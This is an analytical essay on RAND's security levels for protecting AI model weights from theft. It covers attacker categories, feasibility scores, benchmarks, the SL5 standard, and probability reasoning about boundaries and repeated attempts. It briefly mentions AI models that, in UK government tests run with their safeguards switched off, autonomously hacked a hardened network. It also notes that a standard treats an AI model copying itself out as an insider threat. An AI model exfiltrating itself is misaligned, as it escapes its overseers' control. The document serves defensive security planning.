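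Each boundary depends on how bad a missed event is compared with a false alarm. In an invented flood example, townspeople judge that failing to warn of a river above 6 metres is four times as bad as a false alarm. The warning service should then warn when the probability reaches 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 20%. For a river above 3 metres, they judge the two mistakes equally bad, so the boundary is 50%.

Forecasters can be scored using the same penalties, with lower scores being better. At a boundary of p, a false alarm adds p points, a miss adds 1 − p, and a correct forecast adds nothing. If a forecaster believes the true probability is q, forecasting "above the boundary" has an expected penalty of p(1 − q), and forecasting "below" has an expected penalty of q(1 − p). The first is smaller exactly when q is greater than p, so forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. In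 the Sydney example, 136 mm of rain fell. A forecaster who marked "likely" for 100 mm and "possible" for the two higher amounts scores 0.5, while one who marked "unlikely" for all three scores 1.8.

Taggart and Wilke tested the scoring, in which lower scores are better, on a million simulated days. A forecaster with good information about the coming weather averaged 0.066, and one who knew only the seasonal pattern averaged 0.188. Forecasters who had the good information but deliberately warned too often or too rarely averaged about 0.069, slightly worse than the one who used it honestly.

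Each column of such a matrix gives the probability that the outcome will exceed some amount, which is also what a loss exceedance curve shows. The small company could fill one in from its simulation, with columns for losses above $1 million, $5 million and $10 million. The entries for the theft would be 4.75%, 1.3% and 0.25%, and the company would no longer have to decide which severity level to assign to a loss between $1 million and $10 million.

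Taggart and Wilke think their framework suits any field in which the matrix is an adequate model of the risk. But meteorologists have advantages that security teams lack. In their study of a tropical cyclone, one of the forecasting systems runs 51 simulations of the weather at once, and 177 rain gauges measured the rainfall. A company that wants to score its own forecasts has to wait for a year's incidents, and it may not detect them all.

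## How security levels for AI model weights are defined

Companies that build the most capable AI models have very few incidents to learn from. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US non-profit research organisation RAND, lists at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its day leaked permanently. RAND therefore asked experts to judge what attackers could do, and used their answers to define five security levels, SL1 to SL5.

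### Why weights are worth stealing

A model's weights are the learned numbers that hold its capabilities. Producing them takes data, expertise and a great deal of computing. RAND cites estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals a copy of the weights avoids these costs. The thief still needs computers to run the model. They also need to know its architecture, the structure the numbers fit into, but may be able to infer it from the weights. At RAND's 2024 estimate of the running cost, a stolen model could write a million words for less than $7. The thief also escapes the developer's monitoring and restrictions.

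Weights are easier to protect than most other secrets of an AI company, partly because an engineer can't memorise terabytes of numbers the way they can memorise an architecture. Most people who use the weights also don't need to read the whole file. The file's size also gives defenders time. If hardware limits the only outgoing connection to one megabit per second, copying one terabyte takes about 93 days.

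RAND considers only theft, copying or mimicry of weights. Its levels don't cover sabotage or misuse of a model through its normal product, and they don't apply to models whose developers publish the weights.

### Five classes of attack operation

RAND first sorts attack operations into five operational capacity categories:

| Category | People | Time | Budget | Head start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One, with limited professional skill | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None |
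| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure, or an insider's access |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover |
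| OC5: top-priority operations by the top such institutions | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

The categories describe operations, so the same attacker can appear in more than one. A capable criminal group's months-long pursuit of a target is OC3, but its low-priority attempts are OC2. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, whereas OC5 covers only their few highest-priority operations. The budget is for the specific operation and excludes the cost of tools the attacker already has.

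This scale combines money, skill, staff, infrastructure and access. By definition, each category has all the capacities of the ones below it. Insiders are hard to place on the scale because a disgruntled researcher may have little money and no hacking skill but already has access that a criminal gang would have to gain. RAND puts both insiders and criminal gangs in OC3 because defending against either takes a similar investment, although the measures only partly overlap. It acknowledges that the single scale is a simplification and that its categories mark thresholds on a continuum.

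### Thirty-eight attack methods and their scores

RAND then lists 38 methods of attack, which it calls attack vectors, in nine groups. They range from tricking an employee into revealing a password to seizing the building by military force. RAND included a method only if there was evidence that someone had used it successfully, if several experts described cases that never became public, or if most of the experts who commented on it agreed that it was new but likely to work.

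Each method has five feasibility scores, one for each category of operation. A score of 1 means up to a 20% chance of success, 2 means 20% to 40%, 3 means 40% to 60%, 4 means 60% to 80%, and 5 means more than 80%. These are some of the scores:

| Method of attack | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering (deceiving staff) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and using a software flaw unknown to its maker | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
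| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Digital access to a network with no outside connection | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Getting an agent hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Side-channel attacks (reading secrets from signals that equipment gives off) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The 4 for bribery at OC3 means that a criminal gang has a 60% to 80% chance of using bribery to get closer to the weights. The chance of stealing them may be lower, since that can require other methods too. The assumed victim is an average technology company with roughly SL1 protection, plus whatever specific defence the method is meant to overcome. The score also refers to the most capable attacker in the category and to a single operation, so repeated attempts would have a higher total chance of success.

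Readers can translate each score into a range of probabilities, as they can with the likelihood bands in the UK's risk register. Each range is for the probability that the weakness exists, that the attackers can exploit it, and that they would be willing to, given the cost and risk.

### From scores to security levels

RAND assigns a measure against an attack method to the lowest security level whose attackers score above 1 for that method. Side-channel attacks, for example, first score above 1 at OC4, so the first measures against them belong in SL4. RAND thus treats a score of 1 as "likely infeasible", although that score allows up to a 20% chance of success.

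Applying the rule to the full table shows where each method first matters:

| First category that scores above 1 | Number of methods | Example |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 10 | Social engineering |
| OC2 | 5 | Using a software flaw unknown to its maker |
| OC3 | 14 | Bribes and cooperation |
| OC4 | 8 | Getting an agent hired |
| OC5 | 1 | Military takeover |

In its text, RAND counts eight methods that are out of reach for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, although the table lists nine, including military takeover.

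The rule explains very little about SL5. Only one method becomes feasible at OC5, but RAND lists 17 new measures for SL5, most of which are unrelated to armies. The rule determines the level at which protection against a method should start, but not how much stronger that protection must become as attackers improve. For example, RAND asks for protection against the simplest stray-signal attacks at SL4 and for advanced measures, such as adding noise, at SL5.

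At the bottom of the scale, RAND also departs from the rule. Planting a malicious portable device scores 2 even for amateurs, but routine sweeps for unauthorised devices first appear at SL3. RAND explains that the scores informed its choices but that it followed no strict formula. It also considered how measures interact and how many independent layers of defence a system needs, and revised the lists with experts.

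### Outcomes and benchmarks

RAND defines each level by the operations that a system should thwart. It then gives a benchmark, a list of measures that it estimates to be the minimum for that outcome:

| Level | Intended outcome | Some measures that the benchmark adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Likely thwarts amateur attempts (OC1) | Multifactor authentication, access logs, basic security training |
| SL2 | Likely thwarts most professional opportunistic efforts (OC2) | Storage of weights only on servers, encrypted transfers, outside security reviews |
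| SL3 | Likely thwarts cybercrime syndicates or insider threats (OC3) | Restricted software interfaces to the weights, an insider-threat programme, two independent security layers |
| SL4 | Likely thwarts most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions (OC4) | Hardware limits on output rates, confidential computing (hardware that shields data during use), four independent layers |
| SL5 | Could plausibly be said to thwart most top-priority operations by the top institutions (OC5) | A completely isolated network, mathematical checks of key hardware designs, eight independent layers |

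RAND expects systems at the first four levels to "likely" thwart their attackers, but says only that a system at SL5, the highest level, could plausibly do so. In 2024, it judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community.

The benchmarks are cumulative, so each level from SL2 up includes every measure from the levels below. A company with an isolated network but weak passwords wouldn't meet even the SL1 benchmark. This makes sense because attackers can reach the weights by independent routes, so better protection against hacking doesn't make up for poor protection against bribery. Unlike RAND's lists, the averaged index for downtown Chicago that the National Research Council criticised allowed a strong fence to offset a weak gate.

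RAND advises companies to put mature versions of one level's measures in place before they invest in the next. A company that needs to move up several levels within a few years should start the slowest measures early. RAND doesn't specify which models need which level, and it describes its benchmarks as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". Security teams should adapt the benchmarks to their own circumstances.

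### Three meanings of one label

People may use "SL3" to mean a class of attacker, an outcome or a list of measures. RAND uses "OC3" for the class of attack operation, "SL3" for a system that can likely thwart such operations, and "SL3 benchmark" for the list of measures.

A company could adopt every measure in the SL3 benchmark and still fail to achieve the intended outcome, for example if a gang bribes an administrator and the monitoring team misses it. RAND also allows for companies to achieve that outcome with different measures. It suggests using the benchmark to spot a company that consistently falls short of what experts expect, rather than one that reaches the same goal in a slightly different way.

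An auditor can check fairly easily whether a list of measures is in place, but checking whether those measures prevent theft is much harder, because a year without a detected theft is weak evidence when breaches are rare. The feasibility scores can't be used to test this either, because nearly all of them assume a victim with SL1 protection. The claim that the SL3 benchmark stops most OC3 operations therefore rests on expert judgement about the list as a whole.

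### How the experts reached their scores

RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. Six worked on information security for governments, six were prominent in the security industry, four were independent AI experts who had worked at frontier companies, and two specialised in insider threats.

The experts first estimated how feasible the methods were. RAND then showed them provisional scores, asked for corrections and held workshops where they could argue in person. Some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers, so the final scores are rounded and show roughly where opinion centred, rather than calculated averages. RAND ignored claims that a method was infeasible for a class of attackers that had already used it.

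Most experts commented on only a minority of the methods, and RAND encouraged them to concentrate on scores they thought were wrong. An expert who left a score alone may therefore have agreed with it or had no opinion. The published table also doesn't show how much the experts disagreed. A 3 could mean that everyone chose 3, or that half chose 1 and half chose 5.

RAND does describe the experts' disagreements in its text. Their opinions were fairly close on ordinary hacking and on the less capable attackers (OC1 to OC3), but varied much more on physical break-ins, supply chains, spying and the most capable states. They disagreed especially about side-channel attacks and large stocks of unknown software flaws. Most agreed that nobody knew how feasible attacks specific to AI were.

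Experts largely agreed on the benchmarks for SL1 and SL2, argued over details of SL3, and disagreed fundamentally about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 benchmark was enough to stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation, so an average of their views would represent neither group. If the first group is right, the SL4 and SL5 benchmarks add unnecessary expense. If the second is right, the protection SL5 is meant to provide is unachievable.

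Experts disagreed most about measures that would slow down a company's work. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary, unjustified or impossible. They also disagreed about limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Some considered these limits extremely useful and cheap, and others considered them useless and harmful to normal work. The experts overwhelmingly agreed on the value of sound basic infrastructure and confidential computing.

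RAND gives several reasons to suspect its scores are too low. States keep many of their methods secret, most of their known attacks never become public, and new methods will appear. The scores also date from 2024, and RAND marked social engineering, password cracking and the AI-specific methods as likely to change quickly.

### The SL5 Standard

RAND declined to write a standard, but the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, has started one for the highest level. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) takes its main attacker directly from OC5, with 1,000 people and a budget of up to $1 billion. The preliminary draft, version 0.1 from March 2026, concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and hardware. It is an overlay on NIST's catalogue of security controls, so it lists only what SL5 adds or changes. The group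 wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to.

The draft describes a network with no outside connections. Inside it, the systems that handle weights directly are in more tightly isolated "weight enclaves", each within a single building. A physical limit on outgoing bandwidth should prevent anyone from extracting the weights even if the other defences fail. Staff would have to move larger amounts of data on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues say it is an open question whether this would make it impractical to train a model across several sites, whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help, and whether anyone can reliably detect malicious content in training data.

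This standard covers more than RAND's SL5. It protects research secrets as well as weights, and aims to prevent sabotage and disruption as well as theft. It also counts an AI model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider threat, though the draft has no measures specific to this threat. Its definition of SL5 is also slightly more ambitious, because Thiergart and colleagues omit the word "most" from RAND's goal of thwarting "most" top-priority operations.

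According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current best practice at frontier AI companies falls short of SL5, and these companies will probably not reach it before AI automates AI research unless something changes. Sella Nevo, first author of RAND's 2024 report, proposes a US national programme to close the gap in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. MATS, a research training programme, reports that the SL5 team is now building prototype SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier companies.

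### Levels for algorithmic insights

A thief might also want the know-how behind a model, such as a more efficient training method. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to such knowledge. It keeps the five attacker categories but defines separate insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, and renames the original levels for weights WSL1 to WSL5. A company could reasonably aim for WSL4 and ISL2 if it thinks attackers are more interested in its weights, so "SL4" alone no longer identifies what the company is protecting.

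Insights are harder to contain because someone can pass on a valuable idea in a short conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 methods of attack, including six new ones, such as drawing information out of staff in conversation and looking over their shoulders. The main remedy they propose is compartmentalisation, which limits how much any one person knows. It starts as informal need-to-know sharing at ISL2. At ISL5, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments.

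Twenty experts gave yes-or-no answers about whether each method was feasible, and the researchers combined these answers and converted them to a five-point scale. A middling score may therefore reflect disagreement among the experts, whereas in the 2024 table it means a 40% to 60% chance of success. The two sets of scores may not be comparable, even though they look alike.

Experts largely agreed about ISL1 and ISL2 but disagreed about advanced physical protection. Some with a background in ordinary cybersecurity doubted that it was worth its cost, while most from the intelligence community considered it essential for defending against states.

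### Who uses the levels

Twelve companies have frontier safety policies that cover the security of model weights, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, which evaluates frontier AI models. Several of the policies refer to RAND's work but use it in different ways.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, and for models that could automate or dramatically accelerate research in fields such as AI. The recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't commit to following it alone. Its own plan for the second kind of model includes ambitious research projects on security but no RAND level. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, the company argues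 that some commitments make sense only if competitors match them, because otherwise it might fall behind.

Thiergart and colleagues recommend SL5 for nearly the same situation, a company that is close to fully automating AI research. Anthropic's recommendation is also meant to cover attackers backed by top-tier states, but RAND designed SL4 only for those states' standard operations. Their top-priority operations belong to OC5, and stealing the weights of a model that can do AI research could well be one of them.

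Google added recommended security levels to its framework in February 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025). The current version, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, sets "Security Level 2+" for misuse risks, meaning RAND's SL2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Those attackers are in OC3, so the new level in effect falls between RAND's SL2 and SL3. That fits RAND's view of the categories as marks on a continuum, but outsiders can't tell from the "+" how much of the SL3 benchmark is included.

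Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lets the company accept a lower security level if it judges its protections adequate, for example because they match those for similar models elsewhere. If every company used that test, they could all stay at the same low level.

Other documents refer to attackers or outcomes and leave the measures open. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer that promises measures based on RAND's recommendations once its models become dangerous enough. The measures are meant to make theft extremely difficult for non-state attackers and "eventually state-level actors", but in that passage the developer doesn't specify a security level or a date for "eventually". An outline on METR's site, in the vocabulary of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, calls for security that meets at least RAND's SL3 goals. A company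 could meet those goals with measures quite different from the SL3 benchmark, but it would then need another way to show that they work.

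## Range compression and boundaries in the weight security levels

A system that meets RAND's SL3 goal should stop a criminal operation with a budget of $1 million. Suppose one company's system could stop an operation with a budget of $900,000 but not $1 million, while another company's system would fail against one with a budget of $11,000. If both can stop the $10,000 operations in OC2, both are SL2 systems, even though breaking into the first costs about 80 times as much.

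### Hundredfold budget ranges

The budget limits that Nevo and colleagues set for RAND's attacker categories rise in uneven steps:

| Category | Budgets it adds to the category below | Largest budget ÷ smallest | Largest team |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Up to $1,000 | No limit | 1 |
| OC2 | $1,000 to $10,000 | 10 | 1 |
| OC3 | $10,000 to $1 million | 100 | 10 |
| OC4 | $1 million to $10 million | 10 | 100 |
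| OC5 | $10 million to $1 billion | 100 | 1,000 |

The hundredfold ranges do little harm to a company that plans for the top of a range, since a system that can stop a gang with $1 million should also stop one with $20,000. They matter more when someone compares systems that fall short of the next level. A system that fails against an $11 million operation can have the same label, SL4, as one that can stop operations of up to $900 million. Operations with more than $1 billion have no category.

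An attacker's budget and team size can also fall into different categories. A firm that spends $20 million on ten hackers to steal a rival's model has an OC5 budget and an OC3 team. RAND advises readers to pick the category that fits best and adjust their defences where the case differs from it. It also warns that cost is a poor guide to what states can do, because a state that has already built its tools pays little to use them again.

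The feasibility scores lose information at the top of the scale too. For 14 of the 38 attack methods, OC4 and OC5 have the same score, although OC5's largest budget is a hundred times greater. Nine of those methods already score 5, the maximum, for OC4, so they can't score higher for OC5.

### What a score of 1 can hide

Each of RAND's feasibility scores covers a band of 20 percentage points. These equal bands compress low chances most, since a score of 1 covers everything up to 20%. Of the 190 scores in RAND's table, 61 are 1s.

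Nine methods score 1 for OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5. They include getting an agent hired, planting backdoors in security products, side-channel attacks and armed break-ins. Suppose a criminal gang tried all nine against one company and the attempts were independent. If each has a chance p of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)⁹:

| Chance for each method | Score for each method | Chance that at least one succeeds |
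|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.9% |
| 1% | 1 | 9% |
| 5% | 1 | 37% |
| 15% | 1 | 77% |

If the count were eight, as in RAND's text, the figures for 1% and 15% would be 8% and 73%, so the change in count hardly matters. RAND would call the methods "likely infeasible" for the gang in every row.

Each score is for one step against a company with about SL1 protection, so the last column does not give the chance of stealing the weights. A company that meets the full SL3 benchmark should be a harder target, since its insider-threat programme, for example, might also catch a planted agent. The nine chances are also unlikely to be equal, because ten criminals have almost no prospect of carrying out a military takeover.

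The attempts are also probably not independent, because an agent who gets hired can help with the other methods. If the nine attempts always succeeded or failed together, the chance in the last row would be 15% instead of 77%.

Compression gets worse when a theft needs several steps in a row. If three independent steps each have a 15% chance of success, all three succeed about once in 300 attempts. If each has a 1% chance, all three succeed once in a million. Every step in both chains scores a 1, but the first chain is over 3,000 times as likely to work.

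Splitting the lowest score at 1% would have preserved much of the difference between 1% and 15% in cases where RAND's experts could distinguish the two. In other cases, perhaps those involving methods that states keep secret, RAND could have published a range.

### The boundary at 20%

A method that gives OC3 attackers a 21% chance of success scores 2, so RAND's rule calls for measures against it at SL3. At 19% it would score 1, and the measures could wait until SL4.

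Many methods may be close to this boundary. When a method first scores above 1, the score is a 2 in 28 of the 38 cases. If RAND had put the boundary at 40% instead of 20%, all 28 would have moved to a higher category or dropped out:

| Category in which a method first counts as feasible | Methods, with the boundary at 20% | Methods, with the boundary at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 10 | 3 |
| OC2 | 5 | 2 |
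| OC3 | 14 | 14 |
| OC4 | 8 | 10 |
| OC5 | 1 | 7 |
| None | 0 | 2 |

For example, the first measures against flaws unknown to the software's makers would have moved from SL2 to SL3, and those against digital access to an isolated network from SL3 to SL5. Nobody can make the same count for a boundary at 10% or 5%, because the table doesn't show which of the 1s represent values above it.

RAND doesn't base the 20% boundary on the cost of a measure or the harm of a theft. A company can use that cost and harm to set a threshold for a single measure, as with the fixes for the small company's risks. Suppose a $2 million measure would halve the chance of losing a model that cost $200 million to train. Even if the company counts only the training cost, the measure is worth buying once the chance of theft exceeds 2 ÷ (0.5 × 200), or 2%. If one method were enough to steal the weights, it could score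 1 even with a chance of success up to ten times that threshold.

The boundary affected the final benchmarks less than it would have if RAND had applied the rule strictly. A company that disagrees with a borderline score can also adopt the measure early.

### "Likely" and "plausibly"

The definitions of the levels also contain probability words. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" the attackers it is meant to stop, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" them. "Likely" means that success is probable, but a claim can be plausible with only a 30% chance of being true. An SL5 system may therefore be less reliable against its intended attackers than an SL4 system is against weaker ones, and the definitions don't indicate by how much.

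RAND also defines SL2, SL4 and SL5 by the ability to thwart "most" operations, but leaves out "most" at SL1 and SL3. It gives no number for "most" or "likely". Suppose "likely" means more than 66%, as it does for the IPCC, and "most" means more than half. A system would then qualify for SL4 if it had a 67% chance of stopping 51% of standard state operations and a 33% chance of stopping none, so that on average it stopped about a third. A system with a 95% chance of stopping 95% of them would also qualify, and it would stop at least 90% on average.

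Earlier in the same chapter, RAND describes SL5 as a system "protected from top-priority operations", without the full definition's qualifiers "plausibly" and "most". A company that quotes this shorter version promises much more than one that quotes the full definition.

The cautious wording is honest, since some of the experts doubted that any system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. But RAND could have expressed this doubt more clearly by using the same outcome at every level and separately stating its confidence and the range of the experts' estimates.

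### A hardened network for $168

Falling prices may damage the boundaries more than vague words do. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, builds simulated company networks to measure how well models can hack. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models compromised Zero Energy, AISI's hardest network, in every completed run, without human help. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, Zero Energy had no deliberately planted way in.

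Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

By money and time alone, a $168 attack is an amateur attempt. OC1 allows several days and $1,000, enough for five runs at the median price. But the test conditions, which Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) sets out, helped the models in several ways:

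- AISI switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use.
- The network had automated security controls, but no security team watched it or responded.
- A setup error gave the models more internal access than AISI intended. They had no login credentials, but in effect they started with a foothold inside the network.
- The network was smaller than most corporate ones, with no cloud systems or real users. This left fewer ways in but also less to search.

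An amateur with $168 therefore couldn't simply repeat the result against a real company. They would need a model without safeguards, would probably need a way into the network, and would have to avoid its defenders. AISI didn't rate Zero Energy on RAND's scale, so the test doesn't show that a system at SL2 or SL3 would fail. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which includes tests on real software and hardware, the model solved 39% of the "hard" challenges and none of the "elite" ones.

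Safeguards may not keep such abilities from amateurs for long. The Decoder reports that on an easier AISI network, models with published weights trailed the best closed ones by about seven months. A test run of 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes) cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro, whether or not the attack succeeded. AISI cautioned against treating its comparison as a prediction of whether open models would match the most recent jumps in ability.

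Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen more AI-assisted attacks since September, partly because capable open models are cheap. The agency added that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses.

RAND defines an OC1 operation by both its budget and its capability, which corresponded in 2024. If an amateur can now buy the work of a professional team for $1,000, a company has to decide whether to define OC1 by budget or by capability.

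If price defines the attacker classes, OC1 attackers have become more capable, and the company needs more measures to remain at SL1. If capability defines them, an AI-run attack belongs in OC2 or OC3 however little it costs. The benchmarks can then stay as they are, but the company should expect many more attacks of those classes. RAND expects to correct its benchmarks over time, which fits the price definition better. OpenAI uses a threshold based on capability, regardless of price. One way for a model to reach its "Critical" rating for hacking is to devise and carry out new attacks on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal.

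In 2024, a larger budget mostly paid for more and better people. It may now mainly buy more attempts, because at $168 a run, $1 million would pay for almost 6,000 runs of the same model. RAND's scores are for single operations, so they give little information about an attacker who can afford thousands.

The lower boundaries have probably lost more of their meaning than the boundary between criminals and states. All five methods that first become feasible at OC2 involve software flaws or tampering with suppliers' products, and AI agents can do much of that work. Most of the nine methods that criminals lack need people or equipment on site, such as burglars, soldiers or a planted employee. RAND didn't include finding unknown software flaws, which scores 1 for amateurs, among the methods it expected to change quickly.

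### Levels as a common language

Defenders of the levels can reply that they are meant to coordinate goals and investment, which doesn't require precise measurement. RAND wanted AI companies and policymakers to share a vocabulary for attackers, measures and results. More flexible frameworks let each organisation set its own requirements, and RAND observes that organisations can then end up with very different ideas of good security. RAND considers this reasonable when a company mainly risks its own money, but less so when a theft could harm the public.

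The reply is convincing for long-term plans. RAND estimated in 2024 that the measures needed against the most capable attackers might take five years to develop and install. A company that has to redesign its data centres can't wait for experts to agree whether a method has a 14% or a 19% chance of success. If several companies announce that they are aiming for SL4, chip makers know there will be a market for hardware that limits how fast data can leave. A government can also ask every company to meet the same level. Even a badly placed boundary can serve these purposes if everyone uses the same one.

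Coordination requires the label to mean the same thing to everyone. If one company reads SL3 as protection against a $1 million operation at 2024 prices, and another reads it at 2026 prices, they are building different systems under the same name. Adding a date to each claim would fix much of this. From "SL3 against the attackers of December 2026", a regulator could tell when the company last checked its defences against current tools.

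The defence of the levels is weakest for systems near a boundary. A regulator deciding whether a model is safe enough to train needs to know how strong its protection is, but "SL3" covers both a system that barely stops a $1 million operation and one that would hold against $9 million.

### Levels tied to probabilities

Engineers have used levels with published probabilities for decades. IEC 61508, an international standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels (SILs). For protection that acts only on rare occasions, such as a valve that closes when the pressure in a tank gets too high, the levels are:

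| Level | Chance that the protection fails when needed |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% |

Suppose the pressure becomes dangerous once in ten years on average, and the plant's owner will tolerate one explosion in 20,000 years. The valve can fail at most once in every 2,000 times it has to close, or 0.05%, so it needs SIL 3. Each level still compresses a tenfold range of failure probabilities into one label, but even the lowest range has a lower limit above zero, unlike the range for RAND's score of 1. The engineers can also report the 0.05% along with the label.

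A security level can't simply copy this scheme. The probabilities in IEC 61508 come mainly from random hardware failure rates. For design mistakes and software faults, which have no such rates, the standard prescribes development methods that become stricter at higher levels. RAND's benchmarks resemble these prescriptions, which makes sense because attackers look for such mistakes and faults. ISA/IEC 62443, a security standard for industrial control systems, also defines its four levels by the attacker's means, skills, resources and motivation, without failure probabilities.

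Security levels could still state a target probability. In an online forum about AI security, one participant proposed reading "state-proof" as an 80% to 90% chance that a top-priority attack by a leading state fails to steal the weights within two years. If the risk is constant, that means a 5% to 11% chance of theft each year. The proposal specifies an attacker, a period and a probability, whereas RAND's SL5 definition specifies only the attacker.

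It should also specify the number of attackers. If three states each made an independent attempt of this kind, the chance that at least one succeeded within the two years would be 27% to 49%.

Another participant replied that no measures, including the ones RAND lists, could give an 80% chance of holding out for two years. The specific probability showed that the two participants disagreed about what security can achieve. Both could have accepted the vaguer wording that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most such attacks.

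Testers can also check a probability, although the cost rises steeply with the level. If 30 independent mock attacks all failed to reach the weights, the chance of success would probably be below 10%. At $1 million each, the largest OC3 budget, those tests would cost $30 million, which a leading AI company could afford. At the $1 billion limit for OC5, they would cost $30 billion. Thirty runs of an AI attacker at $168 each would cost about $5,000, but they would test protection against only that model, and all thirty might miss the same weakness.

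## Whether a higher security level means a lower risk of theft

Theft can be more likely from a system with a higher security level than from one with a lower level. Suppose one company keeps its best model in an SL4 system and another keeps an older model in an SL3 system. A regulator with time to inspect only one will probably choose the SL3 system, assuming that theft is more likely there, and may be wrong. Risk matrices can also rank risks in the wrong order, but for a different reason.

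### What a nested scale avoids

In a matrix, reversals arise when one risk is more likely and another is more severe. The security levels have a single axis, the capacity of the attacker. An OC4 operation can do everything an OC3 operation can, so a system that stops every OC4 operation also stops every OC3 operation. If systems achieve the stated outcomes, a system at a higher level resists every attacker that one at a lower level does.

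The feasibility scores are consistent with this, since the score for each of the 38 attack methods stays the same or rises from one category to the next.

The argument has a gap because the definition of SL4 requires a system to stop only "most" state operations. A system could do this by stopping hacking, which most of those operations rely on, yet fail against bribery, which criminal gangs also use. The cumulative benchmarks help close this gap because a company must adopt all the SL3 measures, including those against bribery, to meet the SL4 benchmark.

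The levels also avoid most of the problems with doing arithmetic on ranks. RAND assigns measures to levels by checking only whether a feasibility score is above 1, so renumbering the scores from 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 to 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 would leave every measure at the same level. The experts' scores did involve some rough averaging, but the steps between scores are equal because each score stands for a band of 20 percentage points. For example, scores of 1 and 5 correspond to about 10% and 90%, which average 50%, the middle of the band for a 3.

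People who use the levels can still do arithmetic on them. A company may hold the same weights in several places, and RAND considers five settings: training, research, the company's own use, the public service, and customers' premises. Suppose the training system is at SL4 and a customer runs a copy at SL2. The average is SL3, but a criminal gang can target the customer's copy. The lowest level among the copies is the better summary, and it depends only on the order of the levels, not on the numbers assigned to them.

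### Thirty attempts against one

A security level describes how well a system resists an operation. The risk of theft also depends on how many operations the system faces. If each of n independent operations has a chance p of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose a standard state operation (OC4) has a 10% chance against the SL4 system and a 50% chance against the SL3 system. Both figures are compatible with the labels, since an SL4 system should stop most such operations and an SL3 system isn't designed to stop them. The chance of at least one theft is then:

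| | One operation | 30 independent operations |
|---|---|---|
| **SL4 system (10% each)** | 10% | 96% |
| **SL3 system (50% each)** | 50% | Almost 100% |

In each column, the SL4 system is safer, so a company that protects a given model better lowers the risk of theft if the number of attempts stays the same. But if 30 operations target the SL4 system and only one targets the SL3 system, the chance of theft is 96% for the SL4 system and 50% for the SL3 system. In that case, the regulator who inspected the SL3 system chose the one with the lower risk.

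Theft becomes more likely from the SL4 system than from the other system once the SL4 system faces seven operations, which together have a 52% chance of success. To keep the combined chance for 30 operations below 50%, the company would have to limit each operation's chance of success to about 2.3%.

One company could conceivably face 30 OC4 operations in three years. The top cyber powers can each run more than 100 a year, so five of them would each need to run only two a year against that company. Having the capacity doesn't mean that they do this.

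Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use their levels to describe the protection a company would probably need if it wanted to secure something against a given attacker. They don't claim that a level measures risk, so it is a mistake to read one as a probability of theft.

### Why the best-protected models may attract the most attempts

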